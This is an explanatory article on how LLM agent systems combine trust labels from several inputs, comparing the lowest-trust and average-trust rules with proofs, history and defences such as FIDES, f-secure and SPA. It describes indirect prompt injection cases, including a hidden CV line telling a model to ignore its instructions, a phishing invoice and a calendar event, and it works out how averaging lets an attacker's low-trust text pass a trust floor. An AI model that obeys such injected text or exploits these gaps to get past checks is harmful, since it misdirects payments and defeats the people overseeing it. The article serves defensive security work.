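# Combining trust labels from several inputs: the lowest-trust rule and the average-trust rule

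## What trust labels are and why combining them is a problem

A trust label on a piece of data records how much a system trusts the data's origin. Software that runs on a language model needs these labels because the model works with text from very different sources, such as the user's request, a company database, or a web page that anybody could have written. When the model turns several of these inputs into one output, the system has to label the output too. The two most obvious rules are the lowest-trust rule, which gives the output the lowest label among its inputs, and the average-trust rule, which gives it the mean of their trust values. The choice between them determines which actions the system will later carry out or refuse.

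### Agents and text from outside

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to tools, which are ordinary functions that do things like search the web or make a payment. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, called the agent loop. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either an answer in plain language or a request to call a tool with particular arguments, such as an amount and an account number. The application, which is conventional code, decides whether to carry out the request. If it does, it adds the tool's result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. A pipeline is any chain of model calls and tool calls in which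 later steps use the output of earlier ones.

Before each model call, the application joins the whole conversation, including the user's request and any email from a stranger, into a single string. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions to follow and material to work on. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow that line as an instruction instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

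In indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the system writes text that the system later reads, and the model treats that text as a command. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with an early demonstration. The attacker does not have to be present when the attack happens, because the agent fetches the text itself during a legitimate task.

Such text is already common on the web, though much of it is more a nuisance than an attempt to steal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed instances of known injection phrases, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses and two internet-scanning services. The most common template was an instruction for any model reading the page to return random numbers. In 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised pages of this kind, compliance peaked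 at 8% when the models received plain text and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Those rates are low, but an attacker who wants money needs only one success. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a case from another security company, Barracuda, in which hidden text in an invoice email instructed the AI summarising it to add a fake priority action that changed the vendor's payment details.

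### Labels, sources and sinks

Trust labels come from information-flow control, in which a system labels data, carries the labels through computation and checks them before the data reaches anything that can act on it. This approach is older than defences that look for malicious wording, and it does not examine the wording at all.

A source is a point where data enters the system and receives its first label, such as a user message, a database or a web page. A sink is a component that acts on data, such as a payment or email tool. Each sink has a trust floor, the lowest trust value it accepts. Taint tracking, which runs between source and sink, marks untrusted data and carries the mark to everything computed from it.

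In the system that Costa and colleagues built, each tool result arrives with either one label for the whole result or separate labels for its fields. The labels pass from the result to the conversation, then to the model's response, and then to any tool call in that response. Just before the call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy and stops the run if they violate it, so the check does not depend on the model detecting a problem.

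Designers set the floors differently. Costa and colleagues use two levels of trust, and their basic policy allows a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are labelled trusted. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels, ranked from highest to lowest: trusted constants, the user's instructions, tool outputs and external content. It also sets a separate floor for each argument of a tool. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The body of the email has to come from the page, but the recipient should not. A single floor for the whole email tool would either block this legitimate request or let a malicious page redirect the message.

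Researchers disagree even about what counts as a sink. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data from one request to the next, treats the user's screen as a sink with its own policy. By default, Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as harmless and check only tool calls. In Barracuda's invoice case, the fake priority action would have done its damage through the screen, by misleading an employee who believed the summary.

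All these labels concern integrity, which means that only appropriate sources shape data and actions. Systems often also label data for confidentiality, to keep secrets from people who should not read them. The two kinds of label restrict the movement of data in opposite directions. Public data can safely enter a secret file, but secret data must stay out of public files. For integrity, the restriction is on data moving from the low end to the high end, so untrusted data must stay out of a trusted record, though trusted data can safely enter an untrusted document.

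Costa and colleagues show the same reversal with sets of people. Suppose that A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a text made from both, so the set of permitted readers shrinks. If the same groups could have written the two documents, any of the four people may have contributed to the combined text, so the set of possible writers grows. Each piece of data has both a confidentiality label and a trust label, and neither can be inferred from the other. A search of a corporate database typically returns confidential, trusted data, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted data. Confidentiality labels would do little for the invoice in Barracuda's case, because money can go to the wrong account without any secret leaking.

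### Trust in a channel and truth of content

A trust label describes the channel data came through, not whether the data is true. An untrusted web page may be accurate, and a record in a trusted database may be years out of date. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, points out that this limitation also makes labels practical. A system can record that a message came from outside without knowing anything about its subject, whereas a truth label would need some authority that already had the right answer.

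Karunanidhi's experiments show that the channel an input arrives through can reveal little about whether it is true. They used an agent memory, a store of past conversations that an AI assistant searches in later sessions, and a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. Karunanidhi added plainly worded false statements to the store until they made up 1.2% of it. One was that the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number was 20. Accuracy on the benchmark fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A filter screened every new entry for malicious content. It caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it blocked none of the 360 false entries because they contained no instructions for it to detect.

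The opposite case, a version of the store in which the entries holding the correct answers came through untrusted channels, was just as damaging. A ranking that heavily penalised untrusted entries pushed all of them out of the search results for all 120 questions, and accuracy dropped to 0.0417. The tests cover a single memory system, which Karunanidhi also developed, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. But the mechanism is general enough to apply elsewhere, because a ranking by channel discards accurate outside information along with the lies.

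*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, notes that authentication establishes where data came from, but not whether it is safe or correct. For example, a message with a valid signature may still contain a wrong account number.

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so an email announcing a change may be honest. A fraudulent email doesn't need a hidden command, because a false account number in an ordinary sentence is enough to misdirect a payment. Both emails get a low trust label because an outsider could have written either.

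### Many inputs, one text

In an ordinary program, a taint tracker can follow each input through the code. If a line adds a delivery charge to a price, the tracker can label the total based on the labels of both numbers. It can't do this for a model call, because many inputs enter as one string and nothing in the output shows which input produced which word. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how to carry labels through language models as an open problem. According to the paper, a system can for now only assume that the output carries the labels of everything that went in.

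Suppose the output is a request to pay a certain sum to a certain account. Some systems search the inputs for the same digits to find where they came from. Fan and colleagues combine text matching with heuristics and a classifier for the doubtful cases. In a test on 20 real tools, this method correctly identified where values came from 77.4% of the time. Matching also works best on copied text. If a sentence in an email leads the model to pay today when it would otherwise have asked for approval, the payment request may not contain any words from the email.

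The system also can't reliably find out which inputs an answer relied on by asking the model. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to name any information their answer relied on. They then removed the suggestion and asked again to see whether the answer changed. The models' statements scored at most 0.66 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the eleven models acknowledged it in only 1% to 31% of cases.

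Citations are also weak evidence of where a text came from. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) observe that a model can produce identical text whether it took a fact from a document or from its training. They looked inside one fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that its decision to add a citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both the question and the document. One model answering short factual questions is too little to generalise from, but the finding gives no reason to treat a citation as a record of where the words came from. A correct answer doesn't show which evidence supported it either, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing what agents do.

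A system that tracks provenance can therefore record what went into a model call and what came out, but not much about what happened in between, so it has to derive the output's label from the inputs' labels.

### The invoice example

An assistant at a company receives the instruction to pay a supplier's invoice. Before it acts, it reads three things:

| Input | Trust value |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction to pay the invoice | 1.0 |
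| The company's supplier register | 0.9 |
| An outside email with new bank details for the supplier | 0.1 |

The trust values and the trust floor are made up for illustration wherever the example appears. Real systems more often use a few ranked levels, such as the four that Fan and colleagues use. The example uses numbers because averaging requires them.

The model uses these three inputs to produce one payment request, with a sum and an account number. The payment tool has a trust floor of 0.6 for the request as a whole, so the system must give the request a trust value before the tool will accept or refuse it.

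Under the lowest-trust rule, the request takes the email's value of 0.1. This is below the floor of 0.6, so the tool blocks the payment. David C passes on an informal version of the same idea, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

Under the average-trust rule, the request gets (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.667, which is above the floor, so the tool pays.

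## The lowest-trust rule and what it guarantees

The lowest-trust rule, which blocks the payment in the invoice example, began as a way to keep secrets. In the 1970s, computer scientists reversed it to protect important data from unreliable sources.

### From the high-water mark to LOMAC

*Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System* (Weissman, 1969) described a shared computer that held files of different military classifications. ADEPT-50 gave each running job a classification, called a high-water mark, that rose with the files the job opened and never fell. Once a job had opened a top-secret file, the system treated the job as top secret, even if every other file it opened was public.

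Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, noticed that, according to its published description, ADEPT-50 let a job with top-secret clearance write to an existing file of a lower class, regardless of what the job had read. The system worked out the right classification for the job but didn't compare it with the file's before writing the data.

Denning's model has a set of security classes, a rule for combining them, and a relation defining which flows between classes are allowed. A designer has little freedom in choosing the combining rule, because every restriction on an input must also apply to the output. Otherwise, a program might be allowed to store a + b in a file but not a. It could then set b to zero and store a + b, which equals a.

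In 1977 Kenneth Biba, at the MITRE Corporation, used the idea to guard against sabotage. In his low-water-mark policy, each program and each file has an integrity level. When a program reads a file, the program's level becomes the lower of the two levels, and it may then modify only files at or below its new level.

Biba also considered a variant in which the program may write to any file and the file's level drops to match the program's. He thought it unsuitable for a computer system because it reveals improper changes but doesn't prevent them. The lowest-trust rule for model outputs works much like this variant, and the trust floor at the sink adds the prevention that the variant lacks. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, a level that can drop in this way describes a file's quality rather than its importance. In an agent, the label describes the quality of the data, and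 the floor reflects the importance of the action.

By 2000, the low-water mark had reached ordinary Linux machines through a kernel module, presented in Fraser's *LOMAC*, that protected critical processes and files from viruses, Trojan horses and malicious remote users. The project's web page, NAI Labs' *LOMAC*, names Biba's policy as the module's basis. A process could lose its level by reading data from a pipe as well as from a file. In a message to a FreeBSD mailing list, a writer who signed as Tim explained that this happened when low-integrity data arrived through an unnamed pipe, a channel Unix programs use to pass data to one another. An agent's conversation behaves like such a process, because whatever enters it can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

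### Why some papers call the rule a join and others a meet

Comparing labels requires an order. Write x ≤ y when label x is no more trusted than label y. Three conditions make this a partial order:

- Every label satisfies x ≤ x.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x and y are the same label.

The order is partial because it may leave two labels incomparable, with neither at or below the other. The meet of two labels is the highest label that lies at or below both. The join is the lowest label that lies at or above both. A lattice is a partial order in which every pair of labels has a meet and a join. For numbers, the meet is the smaller of the two and the join is the larger, so the lowest-trust rule is a meet.

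Several papers on agents nevertheless write the rule as a join. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, order labels by where data may go instead of by how much it is trusted. Trusted data may flow anywhere, so it sits at the bottom of their order, and untrusted data sits at the top. The least trusted input is therefore the highest, and the join selects it. *SPA* puts trusted data at the top and uses the meet.

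| Work | Trusted data sits at | Combining operation | Trusted combined with untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biba's low-water mark | the top | minimum, or meet | untrusted |
| Wu and colleagues | the bottom | join | untrusted |
| Costa and colleagues | the bottom | join | untrusted |
| *SPA* | the top | meet | untrusted |

The choice affects only the notation. With trusted data at the bottom, a system can combine confidentiality and trust labels with a single operation, because both kinds of label become more restrictive higher in the order. *SPA* needs a mixed operation that takes the join of the confidentiality labels and the meet of the trust labels. In the invoice example, a higher number means more trust, so the operation is the meet.

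### Two levels, a chain, and sets of writers

With only two levels, the output is trusted if every input is trusted, and untrusted otherwise. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent appends a file of medical studies from an external database to a hospital's internally written file of patient observations. The merged file is untrusted, although much of it came from the hospital.

A chain has more levels, but any two of them are still comparable. In the four-level scheme that Fan and colleagues use, a text made from the user's instructions and a tool's output gets the label for tool outputs, and adding a web page lowers the label to the one for external content. On a chain, the lowest-trust rule always gives the label of one of the inputs.

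This stops being true when a label is a set of possible writers. Suppose the purchasing department maintains the supplier register and the legal department drafts the contracts. A payment schedule made from both carries the label {purchasing, legal}, the union of the two inputs' labels. Neither input has that label, and neither department is less trusted than the other. The union ranks below both inputs' labels because each additional writer could have tampered with the text. It is the highest label below both, which makes it their meet.

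The name "lowest-trust rule" is therefore slightly loose in this case, since there may be no lowest input. A sink can still have a floor, in the form of a list of acceptable writers. A tool that accepts text from both purchasing and legal will act on the schedule, but one that accepts text only from purchasing will refuse it.

### The algebra of the rule

The rule has four properties that matter for security, and the values from the invoice example are enough to show them.

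The order of inputs makes no difference because min(1.0, 0.1) and min(0.1, 1.0) are both 0.1. An email has the same effect on the combined label whether the agent reads it first or last.

Grouping the inputs differently doesn't change the result either. If the agent first compares the register with the email and then adds the user's instruction, it computes min(min(0.9, 0.1), 1.0) = 0.1. If it reads the instruction and the register together before opening the email, it computes min(min(1.0, 0.9), 0.1) = 0.1. A developer can therefore split or merge steps without changing the final label, as long as the inputs stay the same.

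Repetition has no effect, since min(0.1, 0.1) = 0.1. Ten copies of an email are worth as much as one.

Finally, an extra input can lower the combined label or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If the agent also reads a company handbook with trust 1.0, the payment request stays at 0.1. An attacker therefore can't raise a text's label by surrounding it with high-trust material.

The rule also does not depend on the function that produces the output, because Denning defines the combining operation independently of it. This suits a model call, where nobody knows the function.

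The lowest-trust rule is the most permissive of the many safe rules, meaning those that never rank an output above any of its inputs. A safe rule's result is at or below each input's label, so it is at or below their meet, and the lowest-trust rule gives exactly the meet. A stricter safe rule could give every output the system's lowest label. Untrusted text would never gain trust, but no sink that requires a higher label would ever act on an output. Denning's model also requires this permissiveness: if a and b may each flow into a file, then a result computed from both may flow there too.

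### A proof that the label survives any number of steps

The guarantee for a single application of the rule extends by induction to a long pipeline, such as one in which an email passes through a summary, a translation and a table before it affects a payment.

In a data-flow graph, each point is a piece of data, and each step adds an arrow from each of its inputs to its output. Sources, including constants written into the program, have no incoming arrows. A step can read only data that already exists, so the arrows never form a loop. When an agent returns to an earlier task, the new result gets a new point. L(v) is the label of point v, and S(v) is the set of sources from which a path of arrows leads to v. If v is itself a source, S(v) contains only v.

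The claim is that L(v) is the lowest label among the sources in S(v).

1. For a source the claim holds at once, because the only label in question is its own.
2. Now take a point v that a step makes from inputs u₁ to uₖ, and suppose that the claim holds for all of them. The rule sets L(v) = min(L(u₁), ..., L(uₖ)). Each L(uᵢ) is the lowest label in S(uᵢ), so L(v) is the lowest label found in any of these sets.
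3. A source leads to v exactly when it leads to at least one of the inputs. The sets S(u₁) to S(uₖ) together therefore make up S(v), and L(v) is the lowest label in S(v).

Since every point is either a source or the result of a step on earlier points, the claim holds for all of them.

A sink with trust floor θ acts on v only if L(v) ≥ θ. L(v) is the lowest label among v's sources, so when the sink acts, every source has a label of at least θ. For example, if the payment tool pays, every source behind the request has a trust value of 0.6 or more.

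The proof works for sets of writers if "lowest" is replaced with "meet", because a floor is at or below the meet of several labels exactly when it is at or below each of them. Biba proved a version for his own policy in 1977, showing that if data can move from one file to another through any chain of programs, the last file's level is no higher than the first's.

A high label guarantees that no low-trust source was among the inputs. But a request can get a low label even when the low-trust source had no effect on it. For example, if the model read the email and ignored it, the request still gets 0.1.

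### Noninterference and where the guarantee falls short of it

The proof covers the actions that a system takes. Noninterference, a stronger property from the older literature on information flow, also covers the actions the system doesn't take. It requires two runs with the same trusted inputs to produce the same trusted outputs, however their untrusted inputs differ.

The invoice example fails this test. Without the email, the payment request has a trust value of 0.9, and the tool pays the supplier. With the email, the value is 0.1, and the tool refuses, even though the trusted inputs are the same in both runs. The outsider can't choose the account, but can stop the payment by sending an email. Wu and colleagues place attacks on availability outside the scope of their defence.

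Control flow creates another gap, because a step can depend on data that it never copies. Denning discusses a short program by Fenton that exploits this. In a version about trust, a is a true-or-false value from an outside email, while b and c both start as false with trusted labels. The program sets c to true if a is false, then sets b to true if c is false. When an assignment runs, the system lowers the changed value's label to match that of the value tested. Otherwise, the label stays the same.

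| Value of a in the email | c after the first test | b after the second test |
|---|---|---|
| true | false, trusted | true, trusted |
| false | true, untrusted | false, trusted |

In both cases b ends up equal to a and carries a trusted label, even though whoever wrote the email controls b completely. The induction proof still holds for the arrows that the system drew, but the system drew no arrow from a to c when the first assignment didn't run, even though a's value prevented it from running. Denning's remedy is to analyse the program in advance and insert an instruction that updates c's label after the first test, whether or not the assignment runs.

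In their agent system, FIDES, Costa and colleagues accept a weaker property than noninterference, called explicit secrecy, which they define for confidential data. For any fixed sequence of steps, secrets must not affect what the agent writes to public places, but the choice of sequence may still reveal something about them. For example, an observer who sees which tools an agent calls might infer a little about what it read. They argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive in practice, because once the agent had called a tool that might read a secret, it could no longer call one that might write somewhere public. Their proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

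### How f-secure, FIDES and SPA apply the rule

The three systems differ mainly in what they let the model see before it decides what to do.

f-secure, the 2024 design by Wu and colleagues, divides the work between a planner and an executor. The planner is a language model that writes the steps, and it may read only trusted data. The executor carries out the steps and may handle anything. Each output gets the combined label of the data that the step used. Before the planner can load an earlier result, a security monitor checks the label of each item in it. If a search returns three emails and one is from a stranger, the planner still gets the other two.

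Keeping the stranger's email away from the planner resembles strict integrity, another of Biba's policies, which forbids a program from reading low-integrity data, rather than lowering the program's level after it does. Wu and colleagues prove a result close to noninterference for the plan. Because a language model may answer the same request in different ways, their result requires the probability of each possible sequence of steps to be the same whatever the untrusted data contains.

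That result protects the choice of steps but not the values the steps pass along. *SPA* points out that f-secure doesn't check the trust of every argument at every tool call. If the user asks the agent to pay the account number in the latest email, the plan can be what the user wanted even though the number comes from a thief.

In the basic design by Costa and colleagues, the planner may read untrusted data, and the system keeps one context label for the whole conversation. When a message arrives, the context label becomes the lower of its current value and the message's own label. The model's next tool call and all its arguments get this label. If the system allows the call, the result gets the lowest label among the call, its arguments and all the stored data that the tool may read.

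In the invoice example, which uses invented numbers, the context label starts at 1.0 with the user's instruction, drops to 0.9 when the agent reads the supplier register, and drops to 0.1 when it opens the email. The label stays at 0.1 for the rest of the conversation, so a later request to pay an unrelated invoice would also get 0.1. FIDES can avoid some of these drops by storing untrusted results outside the planner's context.

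The context label also handles much of the control-flow problem for choices the model makes itself. Each tool call inherits the label of everything in the model's context at that point, so the system doesn't have to determine why the model called one tool rather than another.

*SPA*, published in August 2026, has the model write a complete plan, which can contain branches and loops. Before any tool runs, a checker goes through the plan and computes every label. Besides the labels of the data, the checker keeps a program-counter label for the branch or loop in which each step runs, an idea that goes back to Fenton's work in the 1970s. At a branch, the program-counter label drops to the label of the data in the condition if that label is lower. Every step inside the branch then includes the program-counter label among its inputs.

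Suppose a plan is to pay a supplier if an outside email reports that the goods have arrived. The amount and the account number come from the supplier register. Every argument of the payment has a trust value of at least 0.9, so a check on arguments alone would allow it. But the condition depends on the email, so *SPA*'s rule gives the payment step a trust value of 0.1, and the checker rejects the plan. The rule treats loops the same way, because otherwise a list from an untrusted page could determine how many payments the agent makes.

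Fenton's trick doesn't work here either, because the checker examines both sides of a branch whether or not they will run, and a value created inside a branch doesn't exist outside it. *SPA* still doesn't achieve full noninterference, because it abandons the rest of a plan when a tool fails or returns data in the wrong format. A malformed reply from an untrusted tool can therefore cancel a later trusted step.

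*SPA* also assigns each tool a baseline label for its results. A web search returns untrusted text even when the query is fully trusted. When the system saves a result, it saves the label too, and later restores them together. If the agent reads an account number from an invoice on Monday, the number therefore still has its low label when the user asks for the payment on Tuesday. The induction covers both days as one graph.

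In *SPA*'s tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks, none of 949 attacks succeeded with the label checks on, and four succeeded with them off, all in banking tasks. This small difference is weak evidence about the value of labels, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped almost every attack. In a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, the recorded attack success rate with the checks on was 0.2%, but that includes two runs in which *SPA* had rejected the plan and the benchmark still counted the attack as successful.

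### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proof does not check whether the source labels are correct. Suppose the supplier register has a trust value of 0.9, but suppliers can edit their own entries through a web portal. An attacker who gets into a supplier's account can change the bank details, and the payment request will pass the floor because the system correctly computed its label from the register's wrong one. *SPA* lists incorrect policies among its limitations, since they can block safe work or admit unsafe work.

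The proof also needs an arrow for every input, including easily forgotten ones such as a tool's description, which the model reads before choosing what to call. Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted. *SPA* assumes that an attacker may have written some of them, and offers a mode in which the planner doesn't see the descriptions of the installed tools. In its other mode, a malicious description can still influence the plan. Inputs can also go missing as data moves between components, which can make a label too high but never too low.

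The model is also an input to every step, and much of its training data comes from the open web. If a system gave the model the label of an ordinary web page, every output would have that label, and no sink with a higher floor would ever act. Designers avoid this by stipulating that the model itself doesn't lower the label. Costa and colleagues include the model in the trusted configuration, and Wu and colleagues assume that a model is trustworthy as long as everything in its prompt is. The guarantee therefore covers text that arrives during a run, but not behaviour that somebody planted in the model during training.

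A model can also misread a trusted request, as Costa and colleagues note, or make unnecessary tool calls. The rule doesn't guarantee that trusted data is true, either. If the register still lists an account that the supplier no longer uses, the tool sends the money there even though every label is correct.

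## The average-trust rule, its uses and its failures

The average-trust rule allows the invoice payment because the mean, about 0.667, is above the floor of 0.6. That is the wrong result if the email is fraudulent. But averaging works well in many other situations, and several systems that assess agents use averages or weighted sums.

### What the mean gets right

The average-trust rule uses every input's trust value, not just the lowest. If one of a report's ten inputs has a trust value of 0.1, the lowest-trust rule gives the report 0.1 whether the other nine have 1.0 or 0.1. The average is 0.91 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, which makes it more informative for someone deciding which of two reports to read first.

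The mean also changes gradually. With n inputs, an error in one input's value changes the mean by only one nth of that error. If an administrator gives the supplier register 0.9 when it deserves 0.8, the payment request's mean is too high by about 0.033. An error in the lowest value changes the minimum by the full amount. Adding an input at 0.1 to nine inputs at 0.9 lowers the mean only to 0.82, but lowers the minimum to 0.1.

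Probability theory provides the best argument for the mean. Trust values describe channels, not truth, but suppose somebody has measured how often each source is right, and a source with a value of 0.9 is right 90% of the time. A report takes ten sentences from each of three sources, with values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. On average, 10 + 9 + 1 = 20 of the 30 sentences are correct, so a sentence picked at random has a 0.667 probability of being correct, which is the mean of the three values. If the sources contribute different numbers of sentences, the right answer is a mean weighted by each source's share of the sentences. The calculation holds even if the sources tend to make mistakes together. The minimum would put the report's reliability at 10%, which is far too low.

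Averaging also works well when several numbers are noisy estimates of the same quantity. *DataShield* (2026) presents a method for finding training examples that could make a language model less safe. Several models give each example a risk score, and the method combines the scores. One experiment compared taking the minimum, the maximum and the mean of the scores on four target models, with two ways of removing the risky material and two measures of the outcome. The mean did best in all 16 comparisons. For one target model, a measure of harm was 25.1 with the minimum, 22.4 with the maximum and 11.6 with the mean.

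A standard statistical result probably explains this. If n estimates of one quantity have independent errors with the same variance, the variance of their mean is n times smaller. The minimum and maximum instead select the most extreme estimates, which tend to have the largest errors. But the register's 0.9 and the email's 0.1 describe two different channels, so both may be exactly right, and their mean of 0.5 describes neither channel.

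### What existing systems average

Weighted sums are common in research on trust. *LLM4Trust* (2026) describes them as the basis of statistical methods for estimating how far one party in a network should trust another. *The Trust Fabric* (2025), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, gives as one possible trust score the average of the trust values that other agents assign to an agent. A variant of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, then extends trust along chains of agents. This method scores agents but does not label the data they pass on.

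*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) averages scores for the parts of a single agent run. After the run, ten modules grade matters such as planning, tool choice and security from 0 to 100, and the overall score is a weighted sum of their scores. Security has a weight of 0.08, so without any other rule, a run with 0 for security and 100 for everything else would get 92. Because a weighted average can hide one severe failure behind nine good scores, *AgentAudit* caps the total at 30 if the security score is 29.9 or lower. It does the same for two other modules, which check whether the final answer matches the tools' results and whether the run kept to the expected pattern.

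An agent can still fail completely on one kind of attack without triggering the cap, because the security score is itself a weighted sum over six kinds. Indirect prompt injection counts for 15% of that score. An agent that scored 0 on it and 100 on the other five would get 85 for security, well above the level that triggers the cap, and 98.8 overall if it lost no points in other modules. In practice, a successful injection would probably also lower the agent's score in another module, such as the one that checks whether the user's instruction survived unchanged.

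Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SIEVE*, use a weighted sum to decide whether an agent may act. Their system first derives a plan from the user's instruction. An action that matches the plan, with arguments that ordinary code can verify, runs at once. Every other action gets a score made of four signals, each between 0 and 1:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| A language model's judgement of whether the task needs the action | 0.7 |
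| Similarity between the user's request and the agent's reason for acting | 0.1 |
| Reliability of the source behind the action | 0.1 |
| Low risk of the tool | 0.1 |

The system runs the action if the total is at least 0.8, blocks it if the total is 0.5 or below, and asks the user if it is in between. An action from a source with no reliability can therefore reach 0.9 and run. If that action is a money transfer, which has the highest risk score, it also gets nothing from the fourth signal, but perfect scores on the first two would still bring the total to 0.8, so the transfer would run.

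More generally, a signal can keep the total below a threshold θ on its own only if its weight w is greater than 1 − θ. With a threshold of 0.8, it needs a weight above 0.2, which the language model's judgement has but the source's reliability doesn't.

The system nevertheless did well in tests. On AgentLure, a benchmark whose attacks imitate legitimate parts of the task, it cut the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.94%, and the agent completed 97.5% of the tasks that contained no attack. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 11.99% to 0.34%. When an attacker model with access to the scoring rules reworded the AgentLure attacks to suit them, the rate rose only to 7.5%. Part of the improvement comes from the plan check, which doesn't use the sum. But when Liang and colleagues removed any one of the four signals, attacks succeeded more often, so the source's reliability helped even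 at a weight of 0.1.

In all 19 attacks that succeeded in the main AgentLure test, the user had told the agent to carry out a task described in an outside source, and the attacker had replaced the description. In one case, a calendar event contained an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider, and the system approved it. A trust floor on the event's label would have blocked this attack, but also a legitimate calendar request for the same file.

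### How good inputs hide a bad one

All these systems average something other than the labels of a model's inputs. Designers who label derived data usually give it the lowest label among its sources. *ClawMMU* (2026), which describes a memory design for agents, explains that a summary can repeat any instruction from its source texts, so it can't deserve more trust than the least trusted of them.

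The same point answers the argument from probability. The mean gives the reliability of a sentence picked at random, but the payment tool uses one particular account number, and in a fraud the attacker has chosen it. If the number came from the email, accurate sentences from the register don't make it correct. Even if trust values measure accuracy, the chance that this number is correct is 0.1, not 0.667.

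A short calculation gives the number of good inputs needed to hide a bad one. The trust values in it, and in the rest of the arithmetic on averaging, are made up, like those in the invoice example. Suppose that m inputs have trust t, one input has trust u, and the floor θ lies between u and t. The mean reaches the floor when

(mt + u) / (m + 1) ≥ θ.

Multiplying out gives mt + u ≥ mθ + θ, and collecting the terms with m gives m(t − θ) ≥ θ − u. The condition is therefore

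m ≥ (θ − u) / (t − θ).

With t = 0.9, u = 0.1 and θ = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67, so two good inputs are enough. The mean of all three inputs is then 0.633. Lowering the bad input's value to 0 doesn't help, because the mean is then exactly 0.6, which still meets the threshold.

| Trust floor | Inputs at 0.9 needed to hide one at 0.1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
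| 0.6 | 2 | 0.633 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | 15 | 0.85 |

At a floor of 0.9, no number of inputs at 0.9 can hide the bad one, though eight inputs at 1.0 can.

An agent can easily collect this many good inputs in ordinary work. Before it opens the email, it may have read the user's message, the register, a contract and the company's payment policy. The attacker can also give the agent a reason to open the register and the contract by writing that the new account "replaces the one in your register and in section 4 of our contract".

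Even reading the same document twice can change the decision. The register (0.9) and the email (0.1) have a mean trust of 0.5, so the tool refuses to pay. If the agent reads the register again and the system counts it as a new input, the mean is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.633, and the tool pays. The system could ignore exact duplicates, but the same problem would occur if a database tool returned the register as two pages, which aren't duplicates.

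Weighting the inputs by length makes the average-trust rule worse, because a dangerous text can be as short as one line with an account number. If an agent reads 9,900 words with a trust score of 0.9 and a 100-word email with a score of 0.1, the weighted mean is 0.892.

### Grouping and repeated mixing

The lowest-trust rule gives the same result however a developer divides a job into steps. The mean doesn't, as the invoice shows if each step labels its result with the mean of its own inputs:

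| Order of combination | After the first step | Final value | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs at once | – | 0.667 | pays |
| Instruction and register, then email | 0.95 | 0.525 | refuses |
| Instruction and email, then register | 0.55 | 0.725 | pays |
| Register and email, then instruction | 0.5 | 0.75 | pays |

In the two-step versions, the last input makes up half of the result and each earlier input makes up a quarter, so the email lowers the trust value most when it comes last. Adding a harmless-looking step that first merges the register and the email into a table raises the request's trust value from 0.667 to 0.75, although the request is still based on the same three texts. Moving the email to the end would turn a payment into a refusal. Neither change affects who could have influenced the account number.

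The system can fix this fault by storing the sum of the trust values and the number of inputs in each label, and dividing only when it needs the mean. The instruction and the register give a sum of 1.9 from two inputs. Adding the email gives 2.0 from three, so the mean is 0.667 regardless of the order in which the system combines them. But 0.667 is still above the floor, so this fix does not prevent dilution.

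It also counts a source twice if the source reaches the output by two routes. Suppose one step merges the register with the email, giving a sum of 1.0 from two inputs, and the next step reads this result alongside the register. The sum becomes 1.9 from three inputs, and the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.633. To prevent this, the system would have to keep a list of the individual sources, from which it could compute the minimum just as easily.

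Without the repair, a low value rises a little at every step that adds a good input. Start with the email at 0.1 and mix each result with another document at 0.9:

- A summary of the email and the register gets 0.5.
- A comparison of that summary with the contract gets 0.7.
- A payment proposal based on the comparison and the company's payment policy gets 0.8.

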